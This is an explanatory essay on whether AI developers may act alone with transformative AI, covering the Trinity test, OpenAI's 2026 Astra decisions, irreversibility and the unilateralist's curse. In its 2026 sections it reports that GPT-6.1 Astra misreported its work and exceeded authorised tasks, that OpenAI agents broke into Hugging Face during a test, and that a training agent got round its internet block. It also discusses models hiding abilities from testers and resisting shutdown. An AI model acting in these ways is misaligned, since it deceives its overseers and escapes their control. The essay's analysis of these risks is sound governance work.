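# Unilateral action and global consent in governing transformative AI

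## What does it mean to act alone with a technology that affects everyone?

Unilateral action is a step that one actor can take without the agreement of the others it affects. In the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), the term usually refers to a single company or government deciding whether to release very capable systems, use them privately, or stop others from building them. Such decisions matter most for transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did, or more. A few organisations are trying to build it, and some of the consequences could be permanent and affect everyone. Researchers disagree about whether these decisions need the consent of the wider population, and about what would count as consent among eight billion people.

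### The Trinity test

The closest precedent is the Trinity test of 16 July 1945, when the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, set off the first nuclear explosion. Three years earlier, some of the project's physicists had asked whether such an explosion might burn up the atmosphere.

At a small meeting in Berkeley in 1942, Edward Teller raised the worry that a fission bomb could ignite the atmosphere. The bomb would produce heat without precedent on Earth, and most of the air is nitrogen. If the heat made nitrogen nuclei fuse, and each region of burning air released enough energy to ignite the next, the fire could spread around the planet. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) recounts that Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon head the Los Alamos laboratory, took the train to discuss the worry with his superior, Arthur Compton.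 Meanwhile, Hans Bethe did the calculations and found ignition "just incredibly unlikely", as he said in a 1991 interview that Horgan prints in full in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

Accounts differ on how sure the physicists were by 1945 that a bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. Bethe said that he was completely certain. Wiescher and Langanke point out that nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so nobody could rule out ignition on experimental grounds. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints a 1959 passage in which the writer Pearl Buck reported that Compton had set a limit of about three chances in a million. Bethe replied that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton, and Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, so it is probably best not to rely on the number at all.

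The written argument that people now quote comes from a classified report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller in 1946, the year after the test. They compared the rate at which fusion heats the air with the rate at which energy escapes as x-rays, which hot electrons emit and air lets through. The fire can spread only if the heating is faster than the loss. They divided the loss by the heating, called the ratio the safety factor, and concluded that the loss was always greater, although the margin shrank at very high temperatures. Where they lacked data on fusion, they used a pessimistic guess. Wiescher and Langanke report that experiments at Oak Ridge in the 1950s found the true fusion probability to be lower than they had assumed.

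Even so, the report ends by calling further work on the subject "highly desirable", because the argument was complex and lacked satisfactory experimental foundations. The mathematician Häggström (2025) quotes that sentence in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* and writes as if Los Alamos had the report before the test and went ahead anyway. The report is dated after the July 1945 test, but the experimental foundations were lacking then too.

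In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, the philosopher Ord (2022) credits the scientists for checking at all, but raises objections that would hold even if every calculation was right. Secrecy kept out external reviewers, and the people checking wanted the bomb for their country. It was arguably not for one nation, "let alone a handful of scientists", to decide for everyone else that the checking had been thorough enough. Ord also doubts that the calculations deserved so much trust. Los Alamos scientists assumed that one isotope of lithium would contribute nothing to the 1954 Castle Bravo test, and the yield was three times the 5 megatons they expected.

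That comparison is slightly unfair to the ignition argument, whose assumptions erred toward overstating the danger, whereas the Bravo calculation left out an important reaction. But outsiders in 1945 could not have known which kind of calculation the project had made, because they did not know it had made one. Ord suggests that the project could have set up a "red team" to argue against proceeding and a second group to work on the problem independently. These steps might have improved the physics, but they would not have given anyone outside the project a say.

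Bunk's *How do you end up nervously joking about maybe ending the world?* argues that ordinary people would presumably have refused even a very small chance of destroying the world, and traces much of the scientists' willingness to take that risk to geopolitical competition. By the day of the test, Germany, the rival they had feared most, had already surrendered.

### Two decisions in September 2026

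OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, grades its models against its own Preparedness Framework, which sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities. On 1 September 2026, the company announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra was the first model it had placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, such a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without a person guiding each step. In one expert-led test, Astra built an attack that escaped a hardened browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer running the browser.

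In the same announcement, OpenAI judged the safeguards good enough for release. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that try to trick a model into forbidden cyber work, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI was relying on further layers of monitoring to catch misuse that got past the refusals, and had delayed parts of Astra's development for several weeks while it strengthened those layers. It began the rollout on 3 September and restricted the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers.

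Later that month, OpenAI made the opposite decision about a different model. It said on 28 September that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes misreported what it had done and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar". The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* calls this a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds. It adds that the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which the original press report did not identify.

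Whether one approves of both decisions or only one, OpenAI made them both. It wrote the thresholds, weighed the results and chose. Its account of the release mentions outside red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) and industry partners, but does not say that any of them had a vote. The caution over GPT-6.1 Astra and the confidence over GPT-6 Astra were both the company's own judgments, and different managers could have interpreted the same test results differently.

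The parallel with Trinity has limits. A Critical cyber rating concerns attacks on computers, which are far less serious than the end of life on Earth, and OpenAI published much of its reasoning, whereas Los Alamos classified its own. Häggström draws the parallel with an earlier model, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. In its technical report, OpenAI judged that GPT-4 probably could not yet replicate itself and gather resources, and added that further research was needed to characterise the risks fully. Nothing terrible followed the release, just as the Trinity test did not ignite the atmosphere. Häggström argues that the people in charge could not have known this beforehand. That seems right, but his argument is as much about the quality of their evidence as about their right to decide.

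### Which systems, and which uses

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. AI could transform society without being superintelligent, for example by taking over a large share of ordinary office work. OpenAI's Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra covers a single field, so the rating alone does not show that either transformative AI or superintelligence has arrived. The Astra decisions deserve close attention because, unless something changes, companies will decide about much more powerful systems in much the same way.

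Deployment means putting a trained model to use. Public deployment offers it to customers or to anyone. Internal deployment keeps it inside the company that made it, where it might write code or run experiments long before an outsider sees it. Events in 2026 are strong evidence that internal deployment also concerns the public. In July, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) names that incident as one of two developments that underscored the growing risks of capable systems.

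On 20 September, an agent still in training got around the block on its internet access and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring raised the alarm after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. The agent had contact with the outside world even though a training run is not, strictly, deployment.

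### Releasing, using and preventing

An actor with very capable AI can impose its effects on everyone else in three rather different ways.

A developer can act alone by releasing a system. Release gives a capability to people the developer does not control, and what they do with it can affect people who never use the product. For example, someone could use a model to plan an attack on a hospital that never bought it. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers retains some control over it, as OpenAI did when it limited Astra's cyber features. An open-weight release gives up most of that control, because the developer publishes the trained parameters for anyone to copy, run and alter.

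A developer can also keep the system for internal use. The worry then is more about the concentration of power than about the system spreading. A company or a state could gain a long lead in research or cyber operations while everyone else is unable to object because they don't know the system exists.

The most aggressive option is to use force to stop others from building such a system. Ord gives examples from the development of the atomic bomb. The Allies repeatedly sabotaged the German programme's only supply of heavy water, and Britain and the United States tried to control the world's uranium. They had secured about 90% of known high-grade ore by the end of the war, but the effort could not have worked for long because low-grade ore is too plentiful. The AI equivalent might be an attack on a rival's data centres. AI safety researchers use the term "pivotal act" for a single step by which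 the first holder of very powerful AI prevents anyone else from building a dangerous one. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) argued that stopping the technology would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail.

These are worth keeping apart because objections to one do not always apply to the others. Someone who thinks no company should release a dangerous model on its own authority may still want a responsible government to stop reckless companies. If that government acts without the agreement of the people it affects, it is also acting unilaterally, and the developers it stops will not have consented.

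### Notification, consultation and consent

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI told the public in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in its upcoming model, and gave transparency as its reason for saying so. This was notification, which gives people time to prepare and something to criticise, but no power to refuse. Consultation goes further because the actor asks for views before deciding, though it remains free to disregard them. Consent requires the actor to get permission before going ahead. A rough test for consent is to ask what would have happened if people had said no.

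The Trinity scientists neither sought the wider world's consent nor notified it of the test. OpenAI notified the public about GPT-6 Astra and brought in some outside testers, which is an improvement on 1945 but still falls short of consent. Paying customers cannot give that consent for everyone else, because subscribers who accept the terms of service agree only on their own behalf and have no authority to accept risks for other people.

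Häggström illustrates the difference with a taxi driver who reaches a canal bridge that has begun to rise. The driver asks the family in the back whether to try jumping the gap, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would decline. The driver at least asked, whereas Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has asked few or none of the eight billion people whom Häggström believes his products put at risk. The analogy assumes a known probability, and Häggström concedes that nobody has a reliable estimate for new AI models. It is also far from obvious that eight billion people can each have a veto, as four people in a car can, so much of the debate concerns collective consent, given through a vote or a ratified treaty.

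### Who decides, and why people object

Only a few actors are in a position to act alone. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each test their most advanced models under safety frameworks that they wrote themselves. Governments with jurisdiction over such companies could overrule them, and a rich enough state could run its own project. In the 1940s, by Ord's count, all five major powers of the Second World War tried to build the atomic bomb, each through a national programme. With AI, a company's chief executive now makes some decisions that would once have fallen to a general or a president.

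Companies often make risky decisions without anyone demanding a global vote. Decisions about transformative AI are different, first because they affect third parties. If a bad model harmed only the people who chose to use it, their choice would mostly settle the matter. The objection to acting alone is also stronger when a decision is irreversible. When a company can undo a mistake, the public can complain afterwards and get a remedy, so permission beforehand matters less. OpenAI can withdraw access to a model on its own servers, but it cannot undo a theft that an attacker has already committed with the model's help, and some decisions about AI would be even harder to reverse.

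The remaining difficulty is that no common authority oversees every AI developer in the world. Within a country, a regulator can license a drug or a power station on behalf of people who never hear of the decision. In 2023, OpenAI wrote that efforts to build superintelligence would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, with powers to inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. It said that decisions about deploying the most powerful systems "must have strong public oversight", but admitted that it did not yet know how to let people around the world decide democratically on the limits.

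The release of GPT-6 Astra did not clearly breach that position, because the 2023 proposal applied only above a high threshold of capability and OpenAI has not said that Astra crosses it. The company could also fairly argue that waiting for permission from an authority that does not exist would amount to a ban, and that its rivals might not observe it. But a developer could use the same defence just as easily for a far more dangerous system, as long as each developer judges for itself when the threshold has been reached.

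## Which AI decisions cannot be undone?

A decision is irreversible if nobody can undo it, or if undoing it would require more than anyone would be willing to give up. Most decisions about AI are reversible up to a point. We can judge how reversible a decision is by asking who would have to cooperate to restore the earlier situation, and what would stay changed even if they all did. Offering a model on a company's own servers is among the easiest decisions to undo, and a decision that causes human extinction is the hardest.

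### Degrees of reversibility

A company that hosts a model can withdraw it without anyone's cooperation, and no copy remains outside the company unless someone has stolen the model's weights (its trained parameters). But the company first has to notice that something is wrong. Häggström points out that, at least since GPT-4 in 2023, people have kept discovering previously unknown abilities in advanced models for many months after release, so a model may cause harm well before the company withdraws it.

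An open-weight release is practically permanent after the first few downloads, because the developer can't take it back without the help of everyone who downloaded the model. Meta ran into this problem in 2023, when someone leaked the weights of LLaMA, a language model it had shared only with approved researchers. Meta asked websites to remove the weights, but copies kept circulating. A developer that finds a dangerous ability in an open model can publish a corrected version, but anyone who wants that ability can keep the old one. Users can also retrain an open model so that it stops refusing harmful requests.

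People disagree about how much it matters that published model weights cannot be recalled. If a rival has already published a model of similar ability, one more changes little, and old weights matter less as better models appear. Defenders can also use an open model, for example to find flaws in their own software. These are good reasons to think that many open releases do little harm, but a developer that misjudges the harm still cannot reverse the release.

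A published method is probably even harder to take back than published weights, because deleting every copy of a model does not delete the knowledge of how to train another. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) worries that hardware and algorithms could keep improving during a pause in AI development until people could run dangerous systems on consumer hardware, where nobody could govern them. But a method is useless without chips, data and engineers, and engineers never write down everything they know. Only a handful of organisations may be able to use a published method to build the most expensive systems. While that remains true, published weights may well be more dangerous than published methods.

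Ending an economy's dependence on AI would take cooperation on a much larger scale. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, suggest that once secondary schools have adopted language models, it may be impossible to remove them, even after it becomes clear that they harm learning. They offer this as an illustration and do not test it. A firm that replaces staff with AI loses their skills, and it cannot easily return to the old way of working while its competitors keep the new one. Solar geoengineering, which would cool the Earth by reflecting some sunlight, could create a similar dependence on continued injections of particles. Dependence on AI need not be permanent, since countries have abandoned entrenched technologies such as leaded petrol. But that phase-out took decades, even with a substitute available.

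An AI system that had escaped human control might resist a change of course far more effectively than schools or firms might. Häggström relies here on instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to preserve itself and acquire resources, because both would help it achieve the goal. If that is right, a sufficiently capable system would try to stop people from switching it off. So far, developers have been able to regain control, as OpenAI did when it stopped the training run of 20 September.

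People disagree about how far one can extrapolate from such incidents. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that people who do not build AI systems every day underestimate how easily neat theoretical stories about those systems turn out to be wrong. Häggström quotes the passage in *Full speed ahead!* and answers that if Amodei's experience gives him grounds for optimism, he owes the public the concrete reasoning.

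Taking power back from a ruler who commanded such systems could be almost as hard. Dictators have always depended on soldiers and officials who might refuse orders, and they have always eventually died. AI could plausibly replace many of those soldiers and officials, and people hope superintelligence will greatly extend human life. This is conjecture, and the risk could come from restraint as well as haste. Bostrom notes that the control apparatus needed to enforce a pause on AI could push the world toward totalitarian rule.

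An AI decision that led to human extinction could not be undone. People disagree about how likely that is, and Bostrom points out that even a superintelligence with the wrong goals might not kill everyone.

### Option value

Option value is the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known. Suppose a new system has a 90% chance of being safe, in which case it yields a benefit of 10 in each of two periods, and a 10% chance of being harmful, in which case it causes a permanent loss of 100. Deploying now has an expected value of 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8. If the developer waits one period and learns whether the system is safe, it deploys only a safe system and collects one period's benefit, for an expected value of 0.9 × 10 = 9. Waiting is slightly better, even though it gives up half of the possible benefit.

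Deploying now becomes the better choice if the harm is reversible or if the developer learns nothing by waiting. If the developer could stop the harm at a loss of 20, deploying now would be worth 18 − 2 = 16, while waiting would still be worth 9. If the developer learned nothing by waiting, deploying one period late would have an expected value of 9 − 10 = −1. Never deploying would be worth 0, and deploying now would be worth 8.

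The case for waiting in this example is fairly sensitive to the assumptions. If the chance of harm were below one in eleven, or about 9%, deploying now would be better even with a permanent loss. If the test passed every safe system but missed some harmful ones, it would also have to catch at least 90% of the harmful ones for waiting to match the 8 from deploying now.

That standard is hard to meet for AI. Häggström argues that no finite amount of testing can cover the situations a model will face in use, and that a model might hide its abilities from its testers. If he is right, waiting is valuable only if developers use the time to find better ways of testing. His argument could also support never deploying, but only with a higher estimate of the risk than the 10% used here.

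Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that anyone who thinks transformative AI is possible should favour radical efforts to keep governments' policy choices open. Regulating too early may lock in poorly designed rules, while rules made too late may have no effect. *Radical Optionality* therefore calls for building the capacity to govern AI now, whether one is hopeful or pessimistic about the technology. This seems sensible, but it does not settle what to do about a developer that is ready to release next month.

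### Acemoglu and Lensman's model

Acemoglu and Lensman model a similar trade-off for a whole economy. Each of many sectors can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster but may have disastrous uses. If it does, the disaster comes at a random time and damages every sector using the new technology, in proportion to how capable that technology has become. Some of those sectors can switch back, but others cannot. As time passes without a disaster, society becomes more confident that there will never be one.

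They concentrate on the case in which the damage after a disaster is at least as large as the new technology's output. A planner who wants to maximise expected output, net of damage, should then adopt the new technology in a sector when

αQ_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − α)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

The left side is the output the sector would gain today. Q_O and Q_N are the qualities of the old and new technologies, and α measures how well the new one suits the sector. On the right, μ is the current probability that the technology is the disastrous kind, λ is the rate at which a disaster would then arrive, and η is the chance that the sector could not switch back.

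The bracket contains what a stuck sector would permanently lose, which is the old technology's output plus any damage (δ) in excess of the new technology's output. Dividing by ρ − g, the discount rate minus a growth rate, converts this growing yearly loss into a present value.

The planner in the model is cautious only because of irreversibility. If every sector could always switch back, η and the right side would both be zero, and the planner would adopt the new technology as soon as it was more productive than the old one.

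When sectors differ only in their potential damage, adoption should start with the least dangerous ones and spread as a disaster comes to seem less likely. Adoption is typically slow at first and speeds up only once society is fairly sure that no disaster is coming. The planner eventually adopts the technology everywhere, so the model does not support a permanent ban.

A technology that improves faster should, after an initial period, be adopted more slowly. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a permanent loss that grows by 2% a year has a present value of about 33 times the first year's loss. If the loss grows by 4% a year, that rises to 100 times. Faster growth also means that a short delay sacrifices less, because more of the benefits lie far in the future.

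Private firms adopt the technology too quickly if they bear only part of the damage it causes. Acemoglu and Lensman show that taxes set separately for each sector could correct this completely. If a government cannot set taxes by sector, it can still help by banning the technology from the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough.

The economist Joshua Gans finds that in many scenarios, rules applied after the fact, particularly legal liability, work better than restrictions imposed in advance. But liability requires a surviving victim, a working court and a defendant who can pay, so it suits a faulty hosted model much better than the loss of control over a superintelligence.

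The model's most important assumption for AI is probably that society learns about the danger at the same speed however many sectors use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this by saying that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. If developers instead learn mainly from real use, as they often claim, society would learn less by holding back, and the case for slow adoption would weaken. The model also measures damage in units of output, which fits disinformation or cyberattacks better than extinction. Acemoglu and Lensman call the work a first attempt and ask readers to interpret it with caution.

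### The Faust parameter and accumulating risk

In 2023, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the term "Faust parameter", which Häggström explains as the highest probability of extinction from continued AI development that a person would accept before calling for a halt. Aaronson set his own at 2%. He argued that humanity faces so many other threats that the hope of AI saving us from them is worth the risk. Häggström does not give his own number, but says it is far below the present risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages.

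Häggström warns against applying such a number to each new model. If a 2% risk of extinction is acceptable for one release, it would presumably be acceptable for the next one and for every rival's model too. If the risks are independent, humanity's chance of surviving 35 such releases is 0.98 to the power 35, or about 49%. Keeping the total risk over those 35 releases to 2% would mean limiting each one to about 0.06%. A company that judges its models one at a time can find every risk acceptable without adding them up, and it has even less reason to count its rivals' models.

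Independence is a strong assumption, however. The danger may depend mostly on one unknown fact, such as whether current training methods can keep very capable systems under control. Surviving several releases would then be evidence that the next is safe, much as a quiet year is good news in Acemoglu and Lensman's model. If that one fact decided the outcome for every model, 35 releases would carry the same 2% risk as one. But each generation of models can do things that the last could not, so ten safe releases are weak evidence about an eleventh that is capable of much more. The true figure probably lies somewhere between the two extremes, and no one can say where.

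### The cost of delay

Bostrom thinks that waiting would also cause irreversible losses, beyond the lost benefits discussed so far, which a later launch can partly recover. About 170,000 people die every day, or some 62 million a year. If superintelligence could cure disease and ageing, many people whom an earlier launch would have saved would die during a year's delay. He therefore likens humanity to a patient deciding whether to have a risky operation for an otherwise fatal disease, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

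His calculation takes a "person-affecting" view, counting only the interests of people who already exist. He gives them an average of 40 more years without superintelligence. If the launch goes well, he assumes that medicine will hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them about 1,400 more years. A launch with probability x of killing everyone then raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, or x is below about 97%. This limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If success added only 20 years to the 40, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

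Bostrom then asks how long to wait if safety research lowers the risk every year. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r the continuous rate at which the risk falls. Rearranging his solution shows that it is best to launch when the risk has dropped to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). With no safety progress, the threshold is the same 97%. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the threshold is about 19%, and if it falls by 50% a year, about 3%. Faster progress justifies waiting for a safer system, because each month of delay reduces the risk by more.

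The table gives some of the resulting delays from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Where a cell has two entries, the second applies to people who discount future years of life by 3% a year.

| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | At once | At once | At once; never | At once; never |
| 1% | At once | At once | At once; 29.1 years | 14.3 years; 75.8 years |
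| 10% | At once | 8.1 months; 2.6 years | 9.4 years; 11.3 years | 13.8 years; 15.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months; 7.5 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

In a more elaborate version, Bostrom assumes that safety research speeds up once developers have the finished system to study. In one scenario, artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human-level ability in all areas) arrives in five years. The risk falls by 5% a year until then, by 70% a year for the first few months afterwards, and by 25% a year for the year after that. If the risk today is 20%, the best pause before deployment lasts about nine months. He advises developers to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly toward the capability and then pausing before they deploy it.

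He also lets the developer run imperfect safety tests during the pause, and the results illustrate option value. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average delay from 1.5 to 3 years and reduces the risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, it shortens the delay from 6.3 to 4.2 years, because developers can stop waiting once a system has passed repeatedly, but slightly raises the risk. Testing increases the expected benefit in both scenarios.

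A pause could also go wrong in ways that are hard to reverse. Bostrom lists more than a dozen. For example, research could move into secret military programmes, or capabilities could jump dangerously when the pause ends. A pause that governments present as temporary could become a permanent ban. He says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

Readers have not always taken it that way. Clark (2026), an Anthropic co-founder, introduced the paper in his newsletter, *Import AI 445*, under the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it", although the next line mentioned pausing near the end. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* had predicted that people would quote the paper as a vague argument for acceleration.

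Häggström criticises the paper for leaving out future generations and ignoring consent. He doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000, and he is appalled that in some cases the calculation favours launching immediately at a 95% risk. The 95% figure assumes that safety research makes no progress, so waiting gains nothing, and that people do not discount the future. If they discount it at 3%, the same calculation favours never launching. A result that changes this much with a modest change in the discount rate is a poor basis for an irreversible decision.

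Bostrom notes that the risk figure can also represent the expected share of the population that dies. Under his simplest model, a launch certain to kill 96% of people would then be worthwhile as long as the survivors lived for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find that monstrous, which suggests that average life expectancy misses something important about how gains and losses are distributed. Bostrom does discuss distribution, and finds that the best launch date would generally be earlier for the old, the sick and the poor than for the young and comfortable. So even on his own terms no single date suits everyone, and he leaves open who may accept the risk on behalf of others.

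Another commenter objected that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality, and that humanity would probably be extinct by now if they had. Bostrom answered that he does not regard the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but that it may be part of a more plausible view and so is worth working out. This is a reasonable defence of writing the paper, but it also means we can't take the 97% as his considered opinion of how much risk is acceptable.

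Bostrom acknowledges that on an impersonal view, which counts everyone who might ever live, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they reduce the risk of extinction, as his own work from 2003 showed. This view does not make all risk unacceptable, because humanity faces other dangers while it waits. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and worried that selfish actors would accept more risk.

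Deaths that occur during a delay cannot be undone, and an argument for caution that ignores them is incomplete. But the decision to delay is usually reversible. A government that pauses AI for a year can look at the evidence and end the pause, whereas nobody can reconsider a launch that has killed everyone. Bostrom's strongest answer is that a pause might become permanent in practice, though even then people would still be alive to lift it.

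## Why would well-meaning developers act too soon?

Suppose that every company able to release a dangerous kind of AI system wanted only what was best for humanity. Their estimates of the risks and benefits would still differ, because the evidence is poor. If any of them can go ahead without asking the others, the most optimistic company decides for everyone, and its estimate is the most likely to be too favorable. When any one member of a group can act for all in this way, the group acts too often, even if every member means well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

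Bostrom and colleagues borrowed the idea from auction theory. When several firms bid for an oil field of uncertain size, the winner tends to be the firm that overestimated it most, and so tends to pay too much. Economists call this the winner's curse. Bidders want a profit, but Bostrom and colleagues imagine people who care only about the common good and disagree about what would serve it.

Bostrom and colleagues take one example from the early history of the atomic bomb. In 1939, the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat noticed that splitting uranium releases more neutrons than it takes to trigger the split, so a chain reaction could cause an enormous explosion. He assumed, correctly, that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments, and at first he vowed to tell no one. When war broke out, he decided that Germany was probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off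 Britain's project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat, and left the Manhattan Project. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether he was wrong to speak. They are more certain that Thomas Austin was wrong to bring a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859, which many others could have done but had not.

### One mistake is enough

The model is short. An act has a true value V, which is negative if the act would do more harm than good. Each of N actors sees V plus a random error d, and goes ahead if the total is above zero, which happens when d is greater than −V. Let F(x) be the probability that an error is no greater than x. Each actor then holds back with probability F(−V). If the errors are independent, all N hold back with probability F(−V)^N, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is

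1 − F(−V)^N

Suppose an act has a value of −1, and actors' errors in estimating that value follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A single actor goes ahead by mistake about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one actor does so is 50% with four actors, 58% with five and 82% with ten.

None of these actors is biased, since each is too pessimistic as often as too optimistic. But the pessimists' errors can't cancel the optimists' errors, because one actor holding back does not stop the others from acting. When the act is good, the same arrangement works very well, since only one of the five has to recognise this.

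Value is measured here in units of the typical error in an actor's judgment, so an act with a value of −1 is as bad as one typical error is large. With five actors, somebody goes ahead 84% of the time when the value is −0.5, but only 11% of the time when it is −2 and less than 1% when it is −3. So well-meaning actors rarely do something obviously terrible, unless their judgment is poor. If the typical error were twice as large, somebody would go ahead with the −2 act 58% of the time instead of 11%.

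Judgments about AI seem to vary a lot. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites surveys of more than 2,700 researchers in which between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of disasters such as a permanent loss of human control, while the rest gave lower odds. Nobody can convert these answers into a standard deviation for the model, but they suggest substantial disagreement in the field.

Bostrom and colleagues mostly have irreversible acts in mind, although they think a milder version of the curse applies to reversible ones. Undoing an act still takes resources, and actors who disagree may keep reversing each other's decisions.

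### Majority votes and vetoes

The same five actors do much better under a different decision rule. The table compares a bad act (value −1) with a good one (value +1), using the same errors as before.

| Rule for five actors | Bad act goes ahead | Good act does not |
|---|---|---|
| Any one may act | 58% | 0.01% |
| One named actor decides | 16% | 16% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 3% |
| All must agree | 0.01% | 58% |
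| All five average their estimates | 1% | 1% |

A majority vote goes wrong only if at least three of the five make the same mistake, which happens about 3% of the time. If all five must agree, the bad act goes ahead only if all five make the mistake, which almost never happens. But then a single pessimist can block the good act, and at least one of the five will be pessimistic enough to do so 58% of the time.

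That figure matches the one for acting alone because the two errors involved are equally likely. One person's error above +1 is enough to start the bad act when anyone may act, and one person's error below −1 is enough to stop the good act when anyone may veto. Bostrom and colleagues therefore treat a veto as the unilateralist's curse with the sign reversed. Their examples include treaties that every signatory must ratify and the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution. Davis (2020) applies the point to censorship in *The heckler's veto is also subject to the unilateralist's curse*, arguing that when any one reviewer can stop a publication, the most worried reviewer decides.

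Anyone who uses the unilateralist's curse to argue that AI developers should need universal permission is replacing a group's bias toward acting with a bias toward inaction, though that may still be the right choice. Suppose that safe and unsafe systems are equally common, and that five developers independently judge whether a system is safe, each misjudging 16% of safe systems and 16% of unsafe ones. Requiring unanimity is then better than a majority vote if releasing an unsafe system does more than about 18 times as much harm as blocking a safe one. Most software would fall far short of that ratio, but a system that might kill everyone would probably exceed it.

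### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people who care about the common good and could act alone should become less willing to act, by just enough to cancel the group's bias. They propose the same restraint for people who could block something alone. They call this the principle of conformity and describe three ways to follow it.

People can deliberate together and share their evidence before anyone acts. In the table, averaging five estimates cuts the error rate to about 1%, which is better than a vote because a vote discards how strongly each person feels. But people may not know who else could act. Sharing evidence can itself be dangerous, for example if the evidence is the recipe for an airborne form of HIV. Even people who have seen all the same facts often disagree. In *Unilateralist*, a mailing-list reply, Sandberg (2012) defended pooling knowledge as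 the ideal for perfectly rational people but conceded that it is less effective in practice.

Actors can also discount their own optimism without talking to anyone. A developer about to release a system should ask what it would mean if it were the only one willing to do so. Suppose that good and bad acts (+1 and −1) are equally common, and that one of five actors thinks an act is good while the other four think it is bad. The chance that the act is bad is then above 99%. An actor who does not know what the others think should still reason this way, because its decision only makes a difference if everyone else has held back.

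To calculate the discount, Bostrom and colleagues assume that the true values of possible acts also follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A lone actor should then go ahead if its estimate is above 0. With two actors, each should go ahead only if its estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1. When four actors use a threshold of 1, the chance that at least one goes ahead with the act worth −1 falls from 50% to about 9%, while an act worth +1 still happens about 94% of the time. However, each actor needs to know roughly how many others there are, which is hard if some AI projects are secret. Bostrom and colleagues also doubt that people can reason this way reliably.

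The remaining approach is to defer in action while keeping one's own opinion, or in their slogan, "comply in action, defy in thought". Almost any rule that leaves one decision-maker would remove the bias, and they show that even letting the tallest person decide would work fairly well. More sensible options are to obey existing laws, hold a majority vote, or imagine the result of such a vote and act on it. In 1974, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until they agreed on guidelines at the Asilomar conference the following February.

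Bostrom and colleagues point out that deferring to national law moves the curse to governments, because the country most favourable to the technology will allow it. AI companies have already deferred to one government. According to 2026 press reports cited in *Are frontier models really too dangerous?*, OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of business customers at the Trump administration's request, and Anthropic withdrew a model called Fable in response to the government. Such requests might stop an overoptimistic American company, but they don't restrain developers elsewhere, and they give a single government's errors or political interests much more weight.

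### Rational actors

The actors in the basic model are rather naive because they never consider why nobody else has acted. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a forum post, shows how much this assumption matters. In its example, each scientist in a group must decide whether to publish a risky discovery. Publication is equally likely to be good or bad, and each scientist has a private impression that is right 75% of the time.

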